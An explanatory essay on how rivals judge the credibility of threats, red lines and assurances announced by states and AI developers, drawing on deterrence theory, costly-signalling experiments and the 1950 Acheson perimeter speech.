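# How rivals interpret public declarations of what a state or AI developer will defend

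## How a rival decides whether to believe a public threat or promise

When a government or company publicly announces what it will defend, what it will stop others from doing, or what it will refrain from doing itself, its rivals have to decide what the announcement means and whether to believe it. The same words often support more than one answer. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Read literally, that meant general nuclear war over a single missile. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, noted that such a reaction would have clashed with Kennedy's own defence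 policy, which stressed keeping the response in proportion to the provocation. The strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter read the statement more mildly, as saying that Washington would answer a missile fired at a neighbour as it would answer one fired at the United States, and might still answer with restraint. Schelling did not claim to know which reading was right, and wrote that for all he knew the President meant it.

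Kennedy's sentence was a declaration, which here means a public statement by a state or an AI developer of what it will defend, enforce, prevent or refrain from doing. Other examples are a government's statement of which chips a rival country may buy and a company's statement of how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to hold it back. Kennedy also drew a red line, a stated limit with a threatened response for anyone who crosses it. His aim was deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect harm or failure. A state's declaratory policy is the part of its strategy that it announces so that rivals will take it into account.

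The game-theory lecture notes *Credible Commitments* define a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward an opponent who complies. A threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it works. Deterrence needs both. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also believes "and if you stop I won't". This second part is the assurance, a promise not to harm a rival who stays within the limit.

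Some speakers use strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving unclear whether or how they would respond. Schelling gave two motives for this: an enemy who has to guess may prepare his defences less well, or may worry more. American wording on Taiwan suggests a third motive, which is to address two audiences at once. Trager (2024) notes in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* that US officials usually affirm some commitment to defend the island against attack while also supporting the "one China" policy, which stops short of backing Taiwanese independence. The commitment can warn Beijing against attacking, while the policy can show Taipei that US support has limits.

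### What a threat does to a rival's beliefs

Anyone who makes a threat wants the rival to think them resolved, that is, willing to bear the costs of carrying it out. Unresolved speakers want that too, so they have every reason to use the same words. Suppose that of 100 governments in some position 30 would really carry out a threat and 70 would not, and that all 30 resolved ones issue it. (These numbers are invented, as are all the numbers in the worked examples that follow.) If all 70 bluffers issue the threat as well, a rival who hears it has learned nothing. The chance that it faces a resolved government was 30% before and is 30% now. If only one bluffer in five issues it, the rival might be hearing any of 30 resolved governments or 14 bluffers, and the chance that this one is resolved rises to 30 in 44, about 68%. Write π for the share of speakers who are resolved and b for the share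 of bluffers who issue the threat anyway, and the general rule is

$$\text{belief after the threat} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,b}$$

A rival can apply the same arithmetic to silence. In the second case, 56 governments say nothing, and all of them lack resolve. So when a state that usually announces its red lines leaves a matter out, the omission suggests that it is less likely to defend that matter.

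Bluffers stay quiet when bluffing carries a penalty. A statement that carries the same penalty whether or not the speaker means it is cheap talk, and on its own it leaves b close to 1. Cheap talk can still convey some information. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) traces much of the formal work on the subject to the economists Crawford and Sobel, who showed that messages with no penalty attached can be more precise when the speaker's and the listener's interests are closer together. Rivals usually share some interests, such as avoiding a war neither wants, so they can presumably tell each other something by talk alone, but they cannot tell each other much about the point on which they most disagree.

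A costly signal is a statement or act that would hurt a speaker who does not mean it. It need not hurt an honest sender, as Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. Yoder argues that this gives threats an advantage over reassurances, because a state willing to fight can choose signals that would hurt only a state unwilling to fight. A state that wants to prove it is harmless often can do so only by taking a step that leaves it exposed, so even sincere states hold back. In the example above, if only 15 of the 30 sincere governments dare to send the signal, and 14 insincere ones still send it, a rival who receives it should be about 52% confident that the sender is sincere, instead of 68%.

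### From believing a threat to giving way

A rival can fully believe a threat and still cross the line. In his 1982 article *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis described deterrence as convincing someone that the expected punishment, which depends on its severity and perceived likelihood, outweighs the expected value of the act. Schelling had earlier added a condition in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*. The pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behaviour, since certain death, he remarked, may stun a man but gives him no choice.

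Both ideas fit into one inequality. Let the rival gain B by crossing the line and suffer C if the speaker punishes it. The rival expects punishment with probability p if it crosses and with probability q if it complies. Complying in public also costs it some face, r. Crossing is then worth B − pC to the rival, and complying is worth −qC − r. It holds back only if the second is larger, which rearranges to

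$$(p-q)\,C > B + r$$

If C = 100, B = 30, p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0, the left side is 50 and the right side is 30, so the rival complies. If q rises to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the left side falls to 20 and the rival crosses. The threat is as credible as before, but the rival now thinks complying is less likely to protect it. Schelling saw this danger in discussions of surprise attack, where an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do what one hoped to deter, and to do it sooner. A heavier penalty is a poor remedy because C multiplies the gap between p and q, and no penalty is large enough when that gap is zero.

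The last case returns q to 0.1 and sets r at 25. The left side is 50 again, but the right side is now 55, so the rival crosses to protect its standing. A private message with the same penalty and odds would have worked, because nobody would have seen the rival give way. The speaker may overlook this drawback of public declarations because the rival is the one who would lose standing.

The belief formula supplies p in this one. If resolved speakers always punish and bluffers never do, p is the rival's belief that the speaker is resolved. With B = 30, C = 100, q = 0.1 and no loss of face, the rival holds back only when p exceeds 0.4. Cheap talk leaves p at 0.3 and fails. The signal that one bluffer in five sends raises p to 0.68 and succeeds. A much weaker signal would also deter the rival if it kept a little over a third of the bluffers quiet, even though most would still bluff.

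All of these quantities are the rival's own estimates, and much of what Jervis wrote was about speakers who got them wrong. American planners in the 1960s worked hard to make their threats to North Vietnam credible, that is, to raise p. But they misjudged B, because the North valued reunification enough to fight the war that Washington was threatening. Japan's leaders in 1941 had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, so p was about as high as it could go, but many of them expected a limited war and a settlement, which made C look bearable. Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought an American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans.

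Jervis acknowledged that scholars knew remarkably little about how rivals judge whether a state will carry out a threat (p). A threat is more believable over a large provocation than a small insult, and some states have a reputation for recklessness or firmness. But he had no solid evidence on whether such a reputation belongs to the leader, the regime or the country, or on how fast it fades. He was more confident that leaders generally assume others can see what they intend, especially when they intend no expansion. A leader who assumes this has no reason to worry about whether rivals believe a promise of restraint (q).

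### Four ways to pay for credibility

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by doing something that hurts them only if a rival challenges them and they back down. The usual penalty is an audience cost, the political or reputational damage from publicly going back on one's word. Or they can sink costs by paying up front for something such as a troop mobilisation. In Fearon's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

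Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) starts from the puzzle of why governments often signal with gestures that are neither very expensive nor of much military use. It also cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Quek argues that there are four kinds of costly signal rather than Fearon's two, based on whether the speaker incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on the speaker keeping its word.

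CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*.

| Kind of signal | When the speaker pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | AI examples given by CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it backs down | National AI policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
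| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, at once or over time | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, following through offsets them | More interpretable models, work on standards, alternative design principles |

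A foreign nuclear base combines two of the four kinds of costly signal. Building it is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost, which can be as large as the first. Quek estimated that the United States spent a total of about $384 million on the special infrastructure for storing nuclear weapons at allied airbases, and that keeping the weapons at a single base costs about $260 million a year. But a state can stop paying installments, and if stopping is easy, a rival may give the payments no weight unless the speaker's hands are also tied.

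Reducible costs are the least intuitive kind. The speaker takes a costly step now that will make the threat easier to carry out later, such as building shelters for its civilians, which do little to win a war but make one easier to bear. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, he also said he had evacuated the dependents of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence then reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev had that report in front of him just before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a peaceful settlement. The episode illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because nobody can say how much the hospital order influenced him. The same batch of intelligence included reports that the Pentagon had raised the alert level of US forces and that, according to an American journalist, an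 intervention in Cuba was close. In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that raised credibility even when they were low.

Most real signals combine these kinds. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at once. Distinguishing the kinds still helps a rival decide what to check: whether a past sacrifice was significant, whether the speaker is still making sacrifices, or whether anyone would punish it for reneging. The distinction also helps explain why one kind may suit threats better than promises. Sunk costs, for example, do little to make a promise of restraint credible if a state with aggressive aims would willingly bear them so that it could break its word later.

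CSET's AI examples need the same checking. The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender has paid those whether or not it backs down. Some of the examples would also be weak evidence of sincerity. The companies that need licences bear much of the cost of a licensing rule, and the government trying to convince foreigners that it is cautious bears less. A developer may pay for interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, because customers like them. By Yoder's standard, a rival can learn from such acts only to the extent that a developer or government with other intentions would have declined to do them.

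The brief is more convincing on how signals can fail. American statements about "democratic AI", meaning AI built around human rights and privacy, may send a strong message about values but also alienate partners who do not share them, or invite accusations of hypocrisy. Companies may judge what they stand to lose differently than governments do, some signals are unintentional, and officials may misread signals about a technology they do not know well. It can also be unclear whether a company is speaking for its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power. If a company publishes a limit on its own conduct, a foreign reader may therefore take it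 for a statement by Washington, or discount it because they see the company as an extension of the state.

### The same threat and two kinds of rival

Schelling advised speakers who feared they would not be believed to give up the freedom to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army whose enemy expects it to retreat across a bridge can burn the bridge. Xenophon, expecting an attack, placed his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine so that the enemy could see they had to stand. Chiang Kai-shek put a large part of his best troops on the island of Quemoy, where withdrawal under fire would be difficult, and so committed himself and, probably, the United States. In each case, the other side is left to choose between collision and peace. Schelling thought that when deterrence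 fails, it is usually because someone saw an option that Washington had failed to give up. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) credits him with the conceptual solution to a central American problem after 1945, which was how to make credible threats to fight for interests abroad.

Schelling also thought this works best for deterrence, which asks a rival to go on not doing something. The speaker sets up the tripwire and waits, and each quiet day confirms the assurance. He coined the word compellence for the harder task of getting a rival to do something, or to stop what it is already doing. The speaker then has to act first, set a deadline, say how much compliance is enough, and make the rival believe that giving way will not simply bring another demand. A red line against a project is therefore harder to make work if the rival has already started, even if the declaration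 sounds the same.

All of this assumes that the rival wants something and is judging whether it can get away with taking it. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis argued that a state may also face other kinds of rival. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from a course on American foreign policy, compares his two accounts of how conflict grows. In the deterrence model, conflict grows when the speaker makes concessions to calm its rival. The rival concludes that pressure works and asks for more, and when the speaker finally makes a serious threat, the rival does not believe it. In the spiral model, conflict grows when the speaker punishes or threatens a rival whose differences with it are minor. The rival becomes frightened or angry and arms itself, and the speaker decides that its first threat was too mild.

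The security dilemma underlies many spirals: one side's defensive measures look threatening to the other, which responds in kind. This can happen without either side misreading the other. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and describes a type in which a state takes steps for its own security knowing that they also endanger others.

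The compliance formula shows how a single declaration can deter one rival and provoke another. Suppose it raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, with C at 100 and no loss of face. An expansionist rival with B = 50 was going to cross, since the left side was only 40. It knows that the speaker is reacting to the rival's own ambitions, so q stays at 0.1, the left side rises to 60, and it holds back. A frightened rival with B = 30 was already holding back, since 40 is more than 30. It takes the declaration as new evidence of the speaker's hostility, so q jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the left side falls to 20, and it crosses. This is provocation in the strict sense, because the threat made the rival more willing to do what the speaker wanted to prevent. The effect would probably be stronger than in this example, because part of what a frightened rival gains by crossing is protection, and a threat makes protection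 worth more, so B would probably rise along with q.

The handout offers some tests for judging which kind of rival a state faces. Threats are safer against a state whose aims go well beyond those it admits to. Conceding is riskier when the claim is illegitimate, when the claimant is strong, or when the concession would help it take more. The tests of aims and legitimacy depend on how the rival sees itself as well as on the facts. A state can be aggressive without knowing it, or sincerely believe that its bad claim is a good one, and firmness may then backfire as it does with a frightened state.

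An angry reply might come from a rival that feels provoked or from an expansionist one testing whether a government is bluffing, so the reply alone does not settle which kind of rival the government faces. According to the handout's psychological explanation of spirals, governments underrate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe the other side forced them into it, and assume the other side knows this. They therefore take an angry reply for unprovoked malice from someone testing whether they are bluffing.

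## What experiments show about threats that deter and threats that provoke

It is hard to tell from historical cases whether threats work, because leaders choose when to make them. A government that expects its rival to give way may threaten more freely than one that expects a fight, and the rival may then give way for reasons other than the threat. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the threat at random. They show similar groups of people slightly different versions of the same crisis and compare their answers. Many of these experiments measure one of two quantities from the compliance inequality: p, the chance of punishment that a rival expects if it crosses the line, and q, the chance it expects even if it complies.

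### Whether a costlier threat is more believable

In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four kinds of costly signal and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the tied-hands experiment, for example, people read that X would incur no cost if it carried out its threat and a cost of 0, 2 or 10 if it did not. Everyone then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z did not withdraw, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

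| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high reducible cost raised the rating by 1.84 points compared with no cost, and a high sunk cost raised it by 0.85. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. A high installment cost raised the rating by 0.35, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

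Public declarations work mainly by tying hands, so the gain of 0.46 in that row matters most here. It is modest on a scale from 0 to 6, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. If the penalty made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 3.5% of the time, and Quek made 12 such comparisons. The evidence is stronger for the 0.73-point gap between the low and high penalties, which would appear by chance only about one time in a thousand. Tying hands probably does make a threat more believable, but people already rated the threat 4.45 out of 6 when X had nothing to lose by backing down.

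For every kind of signal except reducible costs, a low cost made the signal no more credible than no cost. Ratings were slightly lower, though the differences could be due to chance. This fits poorly with the belief formula, in which any cost that deters some bluffers should raise the rival's belief. Quek, following Fearon, argues that a half-hearted signal suggests the speaker lacks the resolve for a bigger one. His respondents could see that the scale went up to 10, so they knew X had chosen a low cost. A real rival often doesn't know what other options the speaker had, and may judge a small gesture less harshly.

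Reducible costs look like an exception, because even a cost of 2 raised the rating by 0.93. But comparing them with tied hands is a problem because, in the high-cost versions of the two experiments, X faces the same payoffs once Z has refused to withdraw, leaving aside the costs of war itself. With tied hands, X loses nothing if it fights and 10 if it backs down. With reducible costs, X has already lost 10 but recovers all of it by fighting, so it also ends up at 0 if it fights and at −10 if it backs down. The ratings are correspondingly almost the same at the high cost (4.91 and 4.95) and close at the low cost (4.18 and 4.04).

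The two experiments differ mainly in their costless versions. X had paid nothing and stood to lose nothing in either, yet the rating was 3.11 in the reducible-cost experiment and 4.45 in the other. With groups of about 140 people, a gap of 1.34 is unlikely to be due to chance, and the wording probably caused it. In the reducible-cost experiment, people in the costless group read that X "gets back a value of 0" if it carries out the threat, which may have suggested that fighting would gain X nothing. Low-cost reducible signals may therefore look effective only because the costless group's rating was unusually low.

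Ratings are also only opinions about an imaginary country, and respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. In an earlier study, published in 2016, Quek had people play a signalling game with incentives for playing well. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so paying did convey information. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. A threat that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers in the online version and 56% in a laboratory version with an MIT sample. The signal cost 2 on the same scale of 0 to 10, so a small sunk cost had little effect in both the game and the later survey.

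It takes many players to produce percentages like these, so a wargame in which a few teams act out a crisis cannot provide them. A threat that fails 45% of the time would still deter the other side in all five sessions of such a game about one time in 20, so five successes are compatible with a high rate of failure. A few sessions can show that a particular misreading is possible, and the players can explain how they arrived at it, but the sessions cannot show how common the misreading would be among real governments. Some of what happens will also follow from the rules the designers wrote.

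### Politicians, committees and dictators

Some evidence suggests that politicians read threats much as citizens do. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon compared public threats, which tie hands, with military mobilisation, the usual example of a sunk cost. They presented a hypothetical crisis to members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and to ordinary citizens. Both signals made both groups think the threatening state was more resolved. The politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A declaration may therefore convince one minister but not a colleague with the same career and briefing.

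Ministers also talk to each other before they decide. Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, ran a large experiment comparing groups with individuals. The groups started with a significantly higher estimate of the adversary's resolve (a larger π in the belief formula) but changed their minds less than individuals did when new information arrived. If governments behave like these groups, a state that is slow to make its position clear will find a later signal less useful, even if sending it requires a sacrifice.

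People judge a country's resolve by more than its signals. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a situation at random to estimate how much each one matters. The American citizens in the study paid close attention to a country's capabilities, its stakes in the dispute and its past actions, as well as its signals. So a declaration about something the speaker plainly needs should be easier to believe than the same words about a marginal interest, which fits what Jervis suspected about large provocations and small insults.

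The citizens in that experiment also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision-makers. Audience cost theorists have often predicted the opposite, because voters can remove a leader who backs down. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) reports a more direct test with 1,404 Americans, who took the position of the public in the threatened country. They correctly expected a foreign leader to be punished at home for backing down from a public threat. But they expected similar punishment for a democratic leader and a dictator, and found the two leaders' threats about equally credible.

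These results disagree on whether democracies are at a disadvantage, but neither shows them with an advantage. Part of the disagreement may come from whether respondents were imagining a crisis or a war. In *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*, Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer (2023) surveyed Knesset members and six national samples in four democracies, and found that people rate democracies much more favourably in war than in crises. For US-China rivalry, the American samples mostly show how Americans would hear a Chinese threat, and they cannot show how Chinese officials hear an American one.

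### Whether people believe a promise of restraint

Researchers have studied assurances far less than threats. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a state's power and its reputation for restraint determine whether others believe it will leave them alone once they comply. They tested this with a survey about a dispute in which China made a demand of the United States. They measured assurance credibility by asking respondents whether China would keep contesting the American military presence even if the United States accepted the demand.

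In one regression by Cebul and colleagues, greater Chinese power lowered the credibility of China's assurance by 0.181 (standard error 0.076), and a better reputation raised it by 0.340 (standard error 0.075). The plausible range is therefore about 0.03 to 0.33 for the reduction from power and about 0.19 to 0.49 for the increase from reputation. The evidence for the reputation effect is stronger, but that effect is not clearly larger, since the two are nearly identical in size in another regression.

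When a state gets stronger, a rival that crosses its line is more likely to be punished, which raises p. The survey suggests that the rival also becomes less sure it will be safe if it complies, which raises q. If q rises by more than p, the gap between them shrinks, and a rival that was complying may cross. The survey doesn't show whether a real gain in power would raise q that much, but it gives a reason to expect that rivals would be less likely to believe a state's promises as its lead in AI grew.

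A reputation for restraint could offset this, provided that breaking a promise is penalized. Patell and Guest, who draw on the same finding, doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States appeared to gain by it. If they are right, the penalty has to come from abroad. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* examines that possibility with a preregistered survey experiment, in which the plan of analysis was fixed in advance. Americans read about hypothetical military build-ups by China and Japan. Respondents found a country's future commitments less credible when it had violated a commitment to peace, and a rival country lost more credibility. They still wanted to cooperate with an untrustworthy state on matters of mutual concern.

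Because rivals lose more credibility from a broken promise, a state that breaks its word to an enemy once may ruin its later assurances in the relationship where they are most needed. Expecting this loss also gives a rival a stronger reason to keep its word, and an adversary who understands that can trust it a little more. But the penalty is limited if others will keep cooperating anyway, and a large enough gain from cheating would outweigh it.

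### When firmness frightens its target

The frightened rival in the earlier example took a threat as a sign of hostility. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, uses a survey experiment to look for this reasoning among the Chinese and American publics. The answers fitted the security dilemma, especially among the Chinese respondents. The Chinese public may therefore be more inclined to see American declarations as threats, even though it is the public those declarations most need to reassure.

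In the same experiment, looking at the dispute from the other side's point of view often led people to favour escalation rather than cooperation, even though doing so is a common suggestion for calming a security dilemma. A government therefore cannot count on a rival becoming more accommodating once the rival understands the government's fears. One possible reason for the result is that people who see how threatening their own country looks may conclude that the other side is about to arm, and want to arm first.

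Time pressure may make a threat more likely to provoke. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, argue that people's gut reaction to a challenge is to retaliate and stand firm, while careful thought inclines them towards diplomacy. They support this with an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large-scale text analysis of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Only the experiment provides much evidence about cause, because the people in the other studies were already more or less intuitive for many reasons. If the argument holds, it is a particular problem for compellence, which, as Schelling noted, needs a deadline. A short deadline leaves the rival less time for the careful thought that might lead it to comply.

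Discussion within a government may not help much either. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues report three large group experiments on habits of mind that push people towards conflict:

- Reactive devaluation is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. It would weaken an assurance however well the speaker had worded it.
- Intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that others act on purpose, so that an accident or a clumsy remark looks like a deliberate move.
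- People also take bigger risks when they believe they are losing, which could make a red line less effective against a rival that thinks it is falling behind.

Groups were as prone to these biases as individuals. Putting one person in charge made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as badly as uniform ones.

These studies make provocation plausible, but support for escalation is not the same as support for doing what a threat forbids, which is provocation in the strict sense. A citizen who hears of a foreign military build-up may want a larger defence budget and still want their government to stay well clear of the foreign state's red line. To show provocation, a study must compare people who received a threat with people who did not, and ask both groups whether they support the forbidden act. Even then, the result would apply to the respondents, who rarely make such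 decisions.

### From public anger to leaders' decisions

Public anger can influence a government without determining what it does. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it. This is good evidence that public opinion can influence elected politicians who know what it is.

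Politicians often do not know what the public thinks about foreign policy. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A leader deciding whether to back down from a threat acts on the punishment they expect from the public, which may differ from the punishment they would get. A foreign rival then has to guess what the leader expects, which makes this punishment, known as an audience cost, an unreliable basis for judging the threat.

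Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, but Quek cites several studies, including one by Weiss and Dafoe from 2019, which suggest that audience costs matter in authoritarian states too. A leader there may have reason to fear looking weak to the public after a foreign insult. Officials can also take offence themselves, as Chinese leaders reportedly did at remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Surveys of citizens would not detect this.

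A government's response to a declaration may depend heavily on its leader's advisers. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer, Min and colleagues assembled records of 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views. The study is observational, and presidents may bring in hawks when they already expect a fight. But it covers real decisions, and together with the Knesset results it suggests that a change of advisers could alter a government's response even if public opinion stayed the same.

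### How far the results carry over

Citizens are better stand-ins for leaders than the most common objection to this research assumes. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the gaps in their political attitudes came from the basic make-up of the elite group rather than from any special expertise. This makes Quek's American sample more informative than it first appears, though an average over many politicians does not predict what one head of government will do.

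A more serious limitation is that the scenarios give so little detail. Quek left his countries unnamed to separate the effect of cost from what people already believed about real states. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer, Renshon and colleagues (2023) repeated and extended a range of survey experiments, varying the amount of detail. Telling people that a situation was hypothetical made no real difference to the results, but adding context shrank the effects, and naming the countries changed the results in some situations. The gain of 0.46 from tying hands comes from a scenario with almost no context, so it would probably be smaller in a real intelligence briefing, where analysts would weigh a declaration alongside satellite pictures, trade figures and years of grievance.

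Quek's scenario also concerned territory, where everyone can see whether Z has withdrawn. A limit on building a certain kind of AI model is much harder to observe from outside, and the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. A rival that expects to go undetected will set p low even if it does not doubt the speaker's resolve, and the experiments on resolve do not capture this. The participants in these studies were also judging states, while an executive reading a competitor's safety pledge has to consider customers and investors.

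The largest gap in the evidence concerns Chinese officials. Chinese citizens took part in the security-dilemma experiment, but the politicians in the signalling experiments were Israeli legislators, who work under a free press and face regular elections. The signalling experiments therefore cannot show whether Chinese officials weigh public threats in much the same way, as the comparison of elites and citizens would suggest, or give more weight to what American officials say in private or to what the United States does about export licences.

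## Naming what will be defended, or leaving it vague

A government that lists what it will defend also shows its rivals what it has left out. Under an old legal maxim, naming some things in a statute or contract excludes the rest, and a rival has reason to read a declaration the same way. A government can avoid this by staying vague about everything, but then the things it cares about most get no extra protection.

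Suppose a state has two valuable assets, and a rival sees a 40% chance of being punished if it attacks either one. The rival would lose 100 if punished, sees a 10% chance of punishment even if it doesn't attack, and would lose no face by holding back. The left side of the compliance inequality is then 30, which deters a rival who would gain 25 from an attack but not one who would gain 45. Now suppose the state names one asset as protected, and the rival raises its estimate to 70% for that asset and lowers it to 20% for the other. The left side becomes 60 for the named asset and 10 for the unnamed one.

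The list helps against the rival who would gain 45, because it protects one asset where vagueness protected neither, but it does harm against the rival who would gain 25, because vagueness was protecting both. Naming therefore tends to work better against a determined rival and vagueness against a half-hearted one, and a government often does not know which it faces.

### Acheson's perimeter and the invasion of South Korea

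The best-known case of a supposedly disastrous omission is a speech that US Secretary of State Dean Acheson gave at the National Press Club in Washington on 12 January 1950. He drew the American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific through Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines, leaving out South Korea and Taiwan. He said that nobody could guarantee the places beyond the line against attack, and that their people would have to resist first and then rely on the United Nations.

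North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. Three days later Senator Robert Taft blamed Acheson and President Truman for encouraging the attack, and Dwight Eisenhower blamed the speech during his 1952 presidential campaign. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Dean Acheson Unintentionally Encourage the Start of the Korean War?* (2026) revisits the charge that Acheson gave a "green light".

The historian James Matray compared the charge with Soviet documents released since the Cold War and concluded, in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (2002), that the speech had "no perceptible impact" on the events leading to the war. The North Korean leader Kim Il Sung had been asking Stalin for permission to invade since early 1949. Stalin refused that March, and in September the Soviet leadership refused to approve even a limited attack, partly because it would give the Americans a pretext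 to intervene. On 17 January 1950, five days after the speech, a drunken Kim pleaded with the Soviet ambassador at a lunch and did not mention Acheson. Stalin replied on 30 January that he was ready to help, but that the matter needed thorough preparation and must not involve a large risk.

Kim spent most of April in Moscow, where Stalin told him he now thought an attack possible because of the Communist victory in China, the new treaty between Moscow and Beijing, the Soviet atomic bomb and reports that the American mood was against interfering. No surviving account has Stalin citing Acheson's speech. He also required Mao's consent for the attack, which Mao gave in May. When Matray wrote, only one released document recorded Communist leaders discussing the speech. In it, Mao and the Soviet minister Vyacheslav Molotov complained about Acheson's remarks on Soviet designs in China, and neither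 brought up Korea.

Historians who blame the speech rely heavily on timing. An account from the Hoover Institution treats Stalin's message of 30 January as a general approval of the invasion, and stresses that it came only two weeks after Acheson spoke. The historian Kathryn Weathersby drew a similar inference in 1995. A former Soviet party official also told Sergei Goncharov, John Lewis and Xue Litai that Stalin had studied the speech carefully and that it had influenced him. A former North Korean journalist recalled that Kim was excited by the news. But Bruce Cumings found that a false report in the *New York Times* had led the North Koreans to think Acheson had put South Korea *inside* the perimeter. If so, the speech should have made Kim more cautious.

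The timing argument is weak because so much else had changed. American combat troops had left South Korea in June 1949, and Stalin and Mao knew this, according to a New Statesman review of a newer history based on archives from several countries. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, and Mao proclaimed the People's Republic in October. Acheson wrote that if the Russians had been looking for signs of American intentions, the troop withdrawal and Congress's defeat of a small Korean aid bill would have impressed them more than his speech. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the theory of costly signals would predict the same.

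Matray's own case relies on what people did not say, but no minutes of the April meetings have surfaced, and few documents cover the last two months before the attack. Stalin's belief about the American mood came from "information coming from the United States", which might have included the speech. The documents are much harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that Acheson persuaded Stalin the Americans would stay out. Stalin worried about American intervention until the invasion began. Kim's answer was that he would win before the Americans could arrive, which would have lowered the expected chance of punishment (p) whatever Acheson had said.

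Acheson wanted Congress to pass the Korean aid bill, and he wanted to warn South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, that he could not count on American protection if he attacked the North. He did not intend to list the places America would abandon. His remark about the United Nations proved fairly accurate, since the Americans who fought in Korea did so under a UN mandate, but hardly anyone remembers it. A general sentence about everywhere else does little to cancel the impression left by a list of named places.

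### Four presidential answers on Taiwan

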